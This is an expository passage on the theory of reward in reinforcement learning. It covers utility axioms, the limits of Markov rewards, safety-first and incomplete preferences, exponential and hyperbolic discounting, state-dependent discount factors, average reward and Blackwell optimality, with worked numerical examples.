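When γ(t) is 1, both probabilities in the axiom are one half. Suppose the skipper has an equal chance of a happy career and a miserable one, and a year of waiting must come before one of them. With a discount of 1, she doesn't care which career has to wait, however much better the happy one is, because she is equally likely to go through the year either way and waiting doesn't reduce the weight of what follows. With a discount of 0.9, waiting does reduce that weight, so she would rather put the wait before the miserable career.

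Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already proved a similar result in a different way. Their memorylessness axiom requires that L is at least as good as M exactly when t·L is at least as good as t·M, so a shared past doesn't affect how futures compare. They showed that if preferences satisfy this axiom and the four expected utility axioms, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier can be greater than 1, so later events may count for more. If every policy has a well-defined value on endless runs, some best policy depends only on the present state.

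Under memorylessness, earlier events can't reverse a preference between two futures, but they can change its strength. Suppose a traveller takes a ferry or a bus to a town and then stays in a good hotel or a poor one. The ferry is worth 2 and the bus 1, and the hotels are worth 10 and 4. The ferry leaves the traveller too seasick to enjoy much, so the hotel's value is multiplied by 0.1 after the ferry and by 1 after the bus. The traveller prefers the ferry to the bus as a journey, and prefers the good hotel after either. But the ferry and the good hotel are worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 together, while the bus and the poor hotel are worth 1 + 4 = 5, so the traveller prefers the second plan even though both its parts are worse.

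Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a stronger axiom, called additivity, to obtain a plain sum. It compares two lotteries in which, with some probability, the same opening steps lead to different futures. Replacing those opening steps with others must never change which lottery is preferred. The rest of the two lotteries may differ, so the strength of a preference matters as well as its direction. Additivity requires every multiplier to be 1, which excludes the seasick traveller because the ferry and good hotel would then come to 12. Bowling and colleagues show that additivity corresponds to their axiom with γ(t) = 1, and that memorylessness corresponds to the same axiom when γ(t) can take any non-negative value.

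Some agents care only about where they end up. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess, where only the result counts, with figure skating, where the whole performance does. For chess-like goals they add a stricter condition, under which the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first. Velleman's readers, who prefer a life that improves to one that declines, care about more than where they end up.

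### Two preferences that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues described two kinds of preference that defeat a Markov reward, and these break different conditions.

One of them is the preference, mentioned earlier, about a state the agent never reaches. Suppose two policies both keep the skipper inshore and differ only in whether she would turn back or sail on if a storm caught her offshore. She accepts only the one in which she would turn back. Both policies produce the same histories, so her preference breaks Bowling and colleagues' assumption that people rank policies by the histories they produce. It doesn't break any of the five axioms. If there were even a one in a thousand chance of a gale blowing her offshore, the histories would differ, and a reward for turning back could separate the policies.

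The other kind of preference calls for opposite actions in two states. The skipper who wants exactly one offshore season provides a two-season version of it. Let going offshore earn a in the first season and b in the second, and let staying inshore earn c and d. With a discount γ, her four policies have these values:

| Policy | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore, then inshore | a + γd | Yes |
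| Inshore, then offshore | c + γb | Yes |
| Offshore twice | a + γb | No |
| Inshore twice | c + γd | No |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + c + γ(b + d), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of rewards makes both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

Letting the discount depend on the first season doesn't help, because her preferences break the fifth axiom. After a season offshore she prefers an inshore season next, and after a season inshore she prefers an offshore one. Since γ(t) can't be negative, the first preference requires the inshore season to be better on its own, and the second requires the offshore season to be better on its own, which is a contradiction. The problem disappears if the state also records whether she has already been offshore.

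Abel and colleagues proved only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can single out. Abel and Ho restate the result as though it held for every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always singles out the acceptable policies.

To estimate how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all. They could express fewer when the acceptable policies in a set differed more from one another. Randomly drawn sets may not resemble the goals people have, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem.

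The same work includes a cautious goal that a reward can express. An agent moves around a small grid that contains a target and a fire, and 35% of its moves slip sideways. Under the two acceptable policies, an agent next to the fire chooses a direction from which no slip can lead into the fire, rather than steering towards the target, and waits for a slip to carry it forward. Abel and colleagues' algorithm, which finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, produced one for this task, and a standard learning method using that reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual rewards of +1 for the target and −1 for the fire, the learner settled on slightly different behaviour.

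### Whether safety and gain are always comparable

Completeness may seem the mildest of the axioms, but it is a demanding one for a cautious person. The difficulty isn't just that such a person has several aims. Bowling and colleagues mention a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use, and a complete ranking can include all of these if there is a rate of exchange between them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) likewise accepts that a fixed function can combine an animal's many drives into one number. (Aims that set a minimum requirement raise a problem for independence and continuity, which "Safety as a limit instead of a price" takes up.)

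The harder case is when two goods have no rate of exchange between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives happiness and justice as one example, and a walk on the beach and a breakfast as another. It also cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. Someone might likewise say that a secure life and an adventurous one are each better in some respects, and that there may be no fact about which is better overall.

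A small bonus can show whether someone who can't choose between two options is indifferent or unable to compare them. Suppose a skipper sees a secure career inshore and a risky one offshore as equally good. Adding £10 to the secure career makes it slightly better than before, so by transitivity she should now prefer it to the risky one. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent. Many people would react this way to important decisions, and it is hard to see what mistake they would be making.

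The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers don't think rationality requires completeness. In their view, rationality restricts the judgements a person makes but doesn't require a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that the gaps can be filled without breaking the other axioms.

This reply answers the charge that people with incomplete preferences are irrational, but it doesn't give them a single reward. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, someone might think the penalty for entering ruin should be between 5 and 20 but have no view on where in that range. The table shows the values of three policies at penalties of 5 and 20. The reckless policy, from the earlier example, has a 50% chance of ruin at each step.

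| Policy | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 10 | 10 |
| Always bold | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| Always reckless | −0.9 | −14.5 |

Careful behaviour scores higher than reckless behaviour under both penalties, so this person can confidently prefer it. Whether careful behaviour scores higher than bold behaviour depends on the penalty, and the person has no view on that comparison. The whole range of rewards describes these preferences accurately, but any single reward from the range adds an opinion that the person doesn't hold. A designer who needs one number has to supply that opinion, which in this case determines whether the agent takes the risk.

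### Whether continuity puts a price on catastrophe

Let B be an ordinary day, A the same day with a small gain, and C a catastrophe. By continuity, some probability q of catastrophe makes the gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Setting the expected utilities equal gives

u(B) − u(C) = [(1 − q)/q][u(A) − u(B)]

If someone would accept a risk of up to one in ten million for a gain worth 1 unit, the catastrophe is about ten million units worse than an ordinary day. However large this number is, it is finite, so a large enough gain or a small enough risk will always make the gamble worth taking.

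The game theorist Eilon Solan, quoted in *Normative vs. descriptive* (2010), uses death as an objection to this axiom when he teaches it. If death has a utility of minus infinity, any chance of it makes a gamble infinitely bad, so no probability makes the gamble exactly as good as declining it and staying alive. But plain expected utility can't use minus infinity as a value, because a 1% risk of death and a 99% risk would both have an expected utility of minus infinity and so count as equally bad.

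*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) offers a more workable version. Under its "Safety First" axiom, any gamble with a chance of the catastrophe, however small, is worse than any gamble with none. This breaks continuity because no level of risk makes the gamble exactly as good as the safe option. The gamble is worse while any risk remains and better once the risk reaches zero. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that people who drop continuity but keep the other three axioms still maximise expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers instead of a single number. In the safety-first case, the list has two numbers. The chooser first compares the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and considers the expected utility of the safe outcomes only to break ties.

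No single number can reproduce this ordering in full, which one can see in the two-state example. Let the bold action pay 2 with a chance h of ruin, and let γ be 0.9. Careful behaviour comes out ahead only if the penalty K for entering ruin satisfies

K > 1/h − 9

For a risk of 5%, this gives the earlier threshold of 11, but K must be more than 991 for a risk of one in a thousand and more than 999,991 for one in a million. No finite penalty is large enough for every risk. A designer who knows the environment and the smallest risk in it can still set a penalty large enough to make the agent choose the careful policy. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise note that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment.

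Shakerinava and colleagues prove that even without continuity, there is a policy that is best from every starting point, depends only on the present state and needs no randomness. Their proof requires a discount factor below 1 on every number in the list, including the one for safety, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that considers a catastrophe in fifty years exactly as bad as one tomorrow.

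The practical drawback is greater. Suppose one action has a 0.0010% risk of catastrophe and yields a reward of 1, and another has a 0.0011% risk and yields a reward of a million. A safety-first chooser must take the first. Since almost everything people do carries some risk of death, exact ties in risk are rare, so the chooser would spend a lifetime reducing tiny risks and hardly consider anything else. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend such lists only where people can't trade one aim against another, and admit that these cases may be uncommon.

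*Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) argues that the risks people take in everyday life don't settle whether rationality requires continuity. People cross busy streets in search of a bargain and sometimes drive without a seat belt, which suggests that they put a finite value on their lives. But the question is whether someone who refused such risks would have to be unreasonable. Behaviour is also imperfect evidence of what people value, since a driver without a seat belt may not be thinking about accidents. Still, someone who thinks carefully about the dangers of the road and goes out for a bargain anyway can't also claim that no gain is worth any extra risk of death.

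The philosopher Larry Temkin imagines a sequence of outcomes that starts with something very good and ends in disaster, with each outcome only slightly worse than the one before it. Continuity seems harmless when applied to neighbouring outcomes. Suppose there are twelve outcomes, and at each stage a 90% chance of moving up one place and a 10% chance of moving down one is exactly as good as staying put. Each drop is then nine times as large as the one before it, and the fall from the second outcome to the last is about 3.9 billion times the gain from the second to the first. Because that ratio is finite, someone who accepts all the small trades, along with the other axioms, must also accept a small enough chance of the disaster in exchange for a chance to move from the second outcome to the first.

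Avoiding that conclusion requires rejecting another axiom or refusing one of the small trades. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* suggests that the assumption about neighbouring outcomes is probably the mistake, though it looks harmless. This is more plausible for some disasters than for others. Financial losses can grow a penny at a time, and it would be strange to refuse any trade over one particular penny. But there may be no outcome between the worst survivable injury and death, and a cautious person could refuse to trade at that point.

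## Discounting the future

Under Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, a person's preferences determine the discount factor γ, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The axiom does not address whether a prudent person may choose a value below 1. The answer matters because raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 reversed the ranking of the careful and bold policies.

### Equal concern for every part of a life

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick held that a prudent person gives the same weight to a good whenever it comes, after allowing for how likely it is. Philosophers call this view temporal neutrality. In 1928 the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey applied it to how much a nation should save. He called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. The political philosopher John Rawls agreed with Sidgwick in *A Theory of Justice* (1971),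 arguing that a later good may deserve less weight because it is uncertain, but not merely because it comes later.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a reason other than time itself for caring less about parts of one's future. He thought that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These weaken as a person changes, so it may be rational to care less about a later self who shares few of them. One of his examples is a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. Parfit did not excuse the boy, because if the later self is in some ways like another person, harming him may be morally wrong, as harming anyone else would be.

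Parfit's argument doesn't support a constant γ. Many people change far more between 15 and 25 than between 45 and 55, so ten years would reduce the weight by different amounts at different ages. A discount that varies with the person's state would fit his view better.

In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans asked which rankings of endless streams of consumption are possible. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits him with being the first to derive discounted utility from axioms. Koopmans required the ranking to be continuous and to treat separate periods independently. He also required stationarity, meaning that putting the same first period in front of two streams never changes their order. Rankings that meet such conditions show impatience.

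For a discounted sum, the reason takes one line. An endless run of good days stays the same if one more good day comes first. If r is the reward for a good day and U is the value of the endless run, then

U = r + γU, and so γ = 1 − r/U

If r and U are both positive and finite, γ must be below 1. The impatience comes from requiring a finite value for an endless future, and the argument gives no reason to care less about any particular day. A human life ends, so someone who agrees with Sidgwick can set γ to 1 and still get a finite total. For endless runs, they need one of the criteria in "Long-run averages and the cost of getting there".

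### The chance of not surviving

Temporal neutrality permits discounting for the risk that a good will never arrive. This is Murphy's second reading of γ, in which a run continues after each step with a fixed probability s, whatever the agent does. The agent then receives the reward at step t with probability sᵗ, so the expected total without any impatience is

r₀ + s·r₁ + s²·r₂ + s³·r₃ + …

This is the usual return with γ = s, so a constant chance of ending is equivalent to a constant discount factor. If the agent also multiplies each reward by β per step of delay, solely because of the delay, the combined discount factor is γ = βs. Economists call discounting by β pure time preference, and Sidgwick, Ramsey and Rawls reject it.

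*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, with the risk that a flock of crows will eat them all first. If the crows come at a constant rate r, called the hazard rate, a payoff V at time T is worth e^(−rT)V. With a rate of 0.1 per day and five days to wait, the berries are worth about 61% of their full value.

In the careful-or-bold example, the transition probabilities already include the 5% risk of ruin, so γ should not be lowered to allow for it, because that would count the risk twice.

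The survival reading also limits how much discounting a person can justify. A γ of 0.9 per year implies a 10% chance of dying each year, which would kill half of all people within seven years. A healthy thirty-year-old who discounts this steeply is mostly expressing pure time preference, unless the goods are also at risk. And since the risk of death rises through adult life, a discount rate based on survival would rise with it.

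### Why only exponential discounting keeps choices stable

Let d(t) be the weight a person gives to a reward t steps away. The person compares a smaller reward a at some date with a larger reward b that comes one step later. With t steps to go before the smaller reward, the larger one is better if

d(t + 1)/d(t) > a/b

As the date approaches, t falls. The person's choice stays the same for every possible pair of rewards only if the ratio on the left is the same at every t. If we call that constant ratio γ, then d(t) = γᵗ, which is exponential discounting.

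This argument assumes that the person applies the same weights each day, counting from the present. Weights attached to fixed dates never cause a change of mind, whatever their shape. Consistency also doesn't determine how large γ should be, since a person with a γ of 0.1 is as consistent as one with a γ of 1 and far less prudent.

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t), or more generally 1/(1 + kt). *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) illustrates it with an example from Fedus and colleagues (2019), a choice between a reward of 1 at some step and a reward of 1.1 one step later.

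| Steps until the smaller reward | Value of 1 | Value of 1.1 a step later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Either |
| 365 | 0.00273 | 0.00300 | 1.1 |

A year ahead, the person plans to wait for the larger reward of 1.1, but with fewer than nine steps to go, they take the smaller reward of 1 instead. An exponential discounter never switches, preferring the larger reward at every distance if γ is above about 0.909 and the smaller one if γ is below that.

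Human choices often look more like the hyperbolic pattern. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* reports that hyperbolic curves consistently fit choices between delayed rewards very well. Dasgupta and Maskin give a plausible example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, they put it off. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.02 per day, the earlier task seems less bad on 1 February, at 3.21 discounted hours against 3.25, but on 1 April the later task seems less bad, at 6.25 against 7.

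In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz described three ways such a person might proceed. They lead to different choices in the following example. A bottle of wine would give 10 units of enjoyment if drunk today, 18 at the next step and 33 at the step after that. The owner weights enjoyment at these three times by 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

| When to drink | Enjoyment | Value judged today | Value judged at the next step |
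|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | – |
| Next step | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Last step | 33 | 11 | 16.5 |

A drifting owner plans to wait for 33 but drinks the wine at the next step instead, for 18. Judged from today, that is the worst of the three results. An owner who can precommit leaves the bottle with a friend until the last step and gets the 33. An owner who plans around their later self foresees that waiting will lead to 18, which is worth only 9 today, and so drinks the wine at once for 10.

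An owner who foresees their later choices but has no way to commit therefore drinks earliest of all. Strotz observed that people who expect to raid their Christmas savings put the money into accounts they can't easily draw on. Precommitment gives the present self what it wants, but the later self would have preferred the enjoyment of 18, and hyperbolic weights alone don't determine whose judgement should prevail. A temporally neutral owner faces no conflict, since 33 is the largest enjoyment from every point of view.

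### When the danger is unknown

Falling impatience can also arise from survival risk alone. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, agreed that a known, constant hazard rate calls for exponential discounting, but considered someone who doesn't know the rate. Suppose a promised reward lies in a safe world, where it has a 99% chance of lasting each step, or in a dangerous one, where the chance is 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the reward has a 74.5% chance of lasting the first step. But a reward that has lasted ten steps is almost certainly in the safe world, so it has a 98.9% chance of lasting another.

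Averaging over a continuous range of hazard rates λ can give the hyperbola exactly. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* states the condition as an integral, where f(λ) is the probability density of each rate:

∫ f(λ)e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The density f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k) over hazard rates λ produces hyperbolic discounting. Low rates are the most likely, and the average rate is k. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's account excludes any dislike of waiting. A strict follower of Sidgwick could therefore use hyperbolic weights.

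Such a person would not change course as the date approached. With k = 1, a reward that has lasted 365 steps has a 366/367 chance of lasting one more, so waiting for 1.1 is worth about 1.097, which is still more than the 1 available immediately. The hyperbolic discounter who gives in at the last moment treats the reward as though it had no record of lasting, and again gives it a one-half chance of surviving the next step.

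Dasgupta and Maskin made this objection to Sozou's model as an explanation of the tax and Christmas cases. They also hold that waiting would strengthen the original choice, though by the arithmetic above it leaves the ranking unchanged. In their view, researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for two different things: greater patience in decisions about more distant rewards, which Sozou explains, and a change of mind about a single decision as time passes, which he does not.

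Their own explanation for the change of mind is uncertainty about when a reward will come. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one bush. Raspberries worth 100 should ripen on day 5 and blackberries worth 135 on day 10, but either may ripen early. The chance of early ripening is 25% for the raspberries and 50% for the blackberries, spread evenly over the days before each is due, and the crows' hazard rate is 0.1 per day. At the start, the blackberries are worth 67.5 after discounting and the raspberries 65.2, so the bird watches the blackberries. After four days with nothing ripe, the blackberries are less likely to ripen early than they were at the start. They are now worth 84.4 and the raspberries 90.8, so the bird does better by switching.

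This bird gains by reversing its choice. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have shaped urges to suit such cases, and that the same urges mislead people when the dates are fixed, as with taxes and Christmas. Their model shows that these urges could be useful, but it does not test where they came from.

### A cliff that no fixed discount factor fits

Pitis's objection to a constant γ has nothing to do with changes of mind. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. It can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Pitis assigns these utilities:

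| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Start in the middle and jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| Start in the middle, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| Start high and jump twice in a row to the low path | 70 |
| Start high, wait one step, then jump twice | 60 |

Nothing here looks irrational, yet no fixed γ and reward on three states can reproduce it. Let V be the utility of leaving a path at once, which is 80 from the middle and 70 from the high path. In both cases waiting a step costs 10. If x is the reward for a step along the path, then x + γV = V − 10. Staying forever is worth x/(1 − γ), which works out as

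V − 10/(1 − γ)

Staying in the middle therefore scores 10 points higher than staying high for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, the values are −20 for staying in the middle and −30 for staying high. The intended utilities are 0 and 50 respectively, so the model ranks the two plans in the wrong order.

Pitis's remedy is to let the discount depend on the state and the action. The utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy Π becomes

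U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

where s′ is the next state. On the high path, the plans worth 50 and 60 require R = 25 and Γ = 0.5. On the middle path, the plans worth 0 and 70 require R = 0 and Γ = 0.875. A reward with a memory of the whole walk could also reproduce the utilities, but this version needs only the three original states.

Seven axioms lead to the formula. Four are the expected utility axioms, which Pitis applies to pairs of a starting state and a policy. One of the other three makes two policies equally good if they produce the same course of events. Another, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its later plans the same way just before an action and just after it. The last requires that if two policies agree for the first n steps, the difference in their utilities vanishes as n grows. The form of the formula comes mainly from dynamic consistency. Under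 this axiom, the utility scales before and after the action rank the same lotteries in the same order, so they can differ only in their zero point and their unit. The shift in the zero point is R and the change of unit is Γ.

Nothing in this argument keeps Γ below 1 at every step. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and then jumps to the low path for a utility of 80. With R = 25 and Γ = 1.2, the plan's utility satisfies

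U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives U = 182.5. An agent that never slipped would collect an infinite total, but the chance of never slipping is zero. Earlier economists had ruled out factors above 1 by imagining the same step repeated any number of times before a given future, which would make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that some repetitions are impossible, as when a chess player makes the same opening move again and again, and that an agent needs no preferences about them.

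An agent that always finds the best policy does not need this. For any γ below 1, Pitis constructs an ordinary reward that makes the best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. On the cliff, an agent that maximizes this reward goes down to the low path as fast as possible. But the reward can rank the other policies incorrectly. In the version Pitis works out, staying on the high path has a utility of 50, while jumping to the middle and staying there has a utility of −2. Under the ordinary reward with γ = 0.9, staying high is worth −30 and jumping to the middle is worth −20, so the order is reversed. An agent that never discovers the second jump would therefore leave the high path for the middle one, which is worse.

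Finding out what Γ should be is harder. Pitis admits there is no obvious way to ask people for preferences over whole policies from different starting states. The factor also changes with the length of a time step, and small errors matter. Raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless reward of 1 per step from 100 to about 111.

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to learn a discount factor between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. When the network was trained to reduce the agent's prediction errors, it could do so by lowering the factor, because an agent that gives less weight to the future has less to predict. In one version, the average factor fell to 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments. Wang and colleagues avoided this by checking the agent's estimates against rewards collected over several steps. Their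 factor is mainly a tool for learning accurate estimates, so it doesn't measure how much anyone should care about the future.

### Hyperbolic agents that keep to a plan

Fedus and colleagues built reinforcement learning agents that discount hyperbolically. Their method relies on the fact that a hyperbola is an average of exponential curves. With k = 1, every discount factor from 0 to 1 counts equally:

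∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

The agent learns a separate value for each of several discount factors and adds these values using fixed weights. Moghimi and colleagues object that fixed weights make the agent restart its discounting at every step. The agent then behaves like the drifting wine owner, and its policy may not be the best for any single goal.

Their correction changes the weights as time passes. If wᵢ is the starting weight of the factor γᵢ, its weight at step t is

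wᵢγᵢᵗ / (w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …)

If two discount factors, 0.5 and 0.99, start with equal weights, the 0.99 factor has 99.9% of the weight after ten steps. Someone who has been promised a reward could use the same calculation to work out how likely it is that the world is safe. The corrected agent's policy depends on the time as well as the state, and the agent carries out the plan that was best at the start. In Strotz's terms, it has precommitted. It would take 1 now over 1.1 at the next step, but if the same choice lay 365 steps ahead, it would plan to wait for the 1.1 and would still wait when the time came.

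In one 30-period experiment, a simulated investor with a wealth of 100 could pay 100 for a goal halfway through or 150 for one worth twice as much at the end. Hyperbolic agents with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 43.8% of runs, compared with 27.5% for exponential agents with γ = 0.99. Moghimi and colleagues take this as evidence that exponential discounting can't capture such preferences. With only two goals, however, exponential discounting with a γ of about 0.977 would give them the same relative weight as hyperbolic discounting does. Distinguishing the two kinds of discounting requires a comparison across several delays.

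The larger test used 50 Atari 2600 video games. Moghimi and colleagues trained each agent three times per game, for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and left out some especially hard games. The hyperbolic agents used k = 0.05 and ten discount factors. The table compares the corrected agent with four others.

| Compared with | Other agent knows the time step | Games in which the corrected agent did better | Median improvement |
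|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, as in Fedus and colleagues | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed weights with the time step added | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Only the largest of the ten factors | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| A single γ of 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The 17.0% excludes one game in which the other agent scored zero. The second row is the fairest test of time consistency, because both agents have access to the time step. The advantage there is less than half as large, and part of it may still come from patience. The corrected agent gives more weight to the future as a game goes on, which could raise scores in long games whether or not the agent keeps to a plan. The agent that used only the largest factor was patient throughout and still did worse in most games, but it had no access to the time step.

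## Long-run averages and the cost of getting there

Without discounting, many different policies can have infinite totals on an endless run. Average reward avoids this by dividing the total by the number of steps. For a policy π, the average reward, which researchers also call the gain, is

g(π) = lim E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}]/T as T → ∞

The long-run average weights every step equally, so it doesn't favor earlier rewards and needs no discount factor. In the two-state example, the careful policy averages a reward of 1 per step, while the bold policy averages 0 because ruin eventually comes and the finite reward collected before it becomes negligible over an endless run.

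Under average reward, acting boldly once and carefully ever after has an average of 0.95, since there is a 5% chance of earning nothing from then on. The average would be the same if the bold step earned a million. When the future is endless, no one-off gain can make up for any risk of permanent ruin. The safety-first rule gives the same result, but here it follows from the length of the future.

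Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out a drawback of average reward in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*: it ignores whatever the agent collects in a finite time. A policy that earns 0 for 1,000 steps and 1 at every later step ties with a policy that earns 1 throughout. If each step is a day, the first policy earns nothing for almost three years. If it earned one millionth more than the second policy at every step after that, it would rank higher, although it would need a billion of those steps to catch up in total reward.

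Average reward also can't rank policies that all eventually reach a final state with no further reward, because their averages are all 0. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note this in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* and suggest sending the agent back to the start when it reaches that state, which suits a game it will play many times.

Ranking plans by long-run average reward can reverse their ranking by expected total reward over a single life. Suppose careful behaviour earns a reward of 1 per step with a 1% risk of death at each step, and bold behaviour earns 2 with a 5% risk. The expected totals over one life are 100 and 40, so careful behaviour ranks first. If death is followed by only one step without reward before a new life begins, the long-run averages are about 0.99 and 1.90 per step, so bold behaviour ranks first.

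### Bias and Blackwell optimality

The usual repair is to rank policies by average reward and break ties by what the agent gains or loses before it settles down. The bias of a policy adds up the differences between its rewards and its own average:

b(π) = lim E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + … + (r_{T−1} − g)] as T → ∞

If this sum keeps oscillating, researchers average its successive values over the long run. The policy with the slow start falls short by 1 in each of its first 1,000 steps, so its bias is −1,000, while the policy that earns 1 throughout has a bias of 0. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average reward.

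In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell showed how these quantities relate to the discounted value:

V(π) = g/(1 − γ) + b + e

The remainder e shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9999, the slow starter is worth about 9,048 and the other policy 10,000. The gap of 952 is close to the difference in bias, and it approaches 1,000 as γ rises. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) uses this connection to define a bias-optimal policy as one whose shortfall from the best discounted value shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1.

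Policies can also tie on bias. Dewanto and Gallagher describe two routes that each collect a total reward of 2 before all reward stops. If one route gives 2 immediately and the other gives 1 immediately and 1 at the next step, both have an average reward of 0 and a bias of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ, so the first is higher whenever γ is below 1.

Blackwell optimality settles such ties. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is best from every state at all discount factors from some level up to, but not including, 1. Here only the first route qualifies. A strict follower of Sidgwick might object that the two routes contain the same amount of reward and differ only in timing. But Blackwell optimality favors earlier rewards only when policies have the same average reward and bias.

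*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this preference to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Among the policies most likely to succeed, Blackwell optimality selects the one with the shortest reasoning. A lower discount factor could favour even shorter reasoning that is more often wrong.

### The Blackwell discount factor

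A Blackwell-optimal policy exists in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof, which Grand-Clément and Petrik set out, uses the fact that a policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also such a ratio, so unless it is 0 everywhere, it is 0 at only finitely many discount factors. Above the largest of these, the ranking of the two policies never changes. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the state, there is a discount factor above which the ranking of all of them stays the same.

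Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every policy that maximises the discounted sum is also Blackwell-optimal. In the two-state example it is about 0.952, the point where careful behaviour overtakes bold behaviour. Raising the discount factor further does not change what the agent should do.

They give an example that shows how easily one can set this level too low. An agent chooses once among three plans, after which there is no more reward:

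| Plan | Rewards | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
| C | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 |

Plan A is best when γ is below 1/4, plan B between 1/4 and 1/2, and plan A again above 1/2. But at exactly 3/4, plan C ties with plan A at a value of 1, so an agent with that discount factor might choose plan C, even though only plan A is Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. With longer sequences of rewards, the better of two policies can change any number of times as γ rises, so finding that the same policy is best at several discount factors doesn't prove that it will be best at higher ones.

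Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive an upper limit for the Blackwell discount factor from the number of states and the size and precision of the rewards and probabilities. It applies to any finite environment whose rewards and probabilities are fractions, but it can be far above the true value. For the two-state example, their formula gives a number with 27 nines after the decimal point, although 0.953 would be enough.

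A closer estimate requires detailed knowledge of the environment. If the risk of ruin from the bold action falls from 5% to one in a thousand, the Blackwell discount factor rises from 0.952 to about 0.999. At one in a million, it is about 0.999999. If there is no risk, bold behaviour is best at every discount factor and the Blackwell discount factor drops to 0. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, note that the factor can jump like this when the environment changes slightly, which is a problem when the data are noisy. An agent that has acted boldly for 10,000 steps without harm has almost no evidence about whether the risk is one in a million or zero.

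Setting γ extremely close to 1 doesn't solve the problem in practice. In a grid navigation task where the Blackwell discount factor was about 0.83, Dewanto and Gallagher found that higher values slowed learning and lower ones led to worse policies. They add that when γ is too close to 1, a computer's limited precision may be enough to distinguish policies only by average reward or bias, not by the finer differences that Blackwell optimality depends on.

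### Whether discounting gives an objective

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, make a more basic criticism of discounting in endless tasks. An optimisation problem needs one number for each candidate, but a policy has a separate discounted value in every state. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

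This isn't a problem when the agent can follow any policy, because a single policy is then best in every state. But in large environments, agents rely on function approximators such as neural networks, which treat similar states alike and can't represent every policy. The best policy may then be unavailable, and the remaining ones may be impossible to rank.

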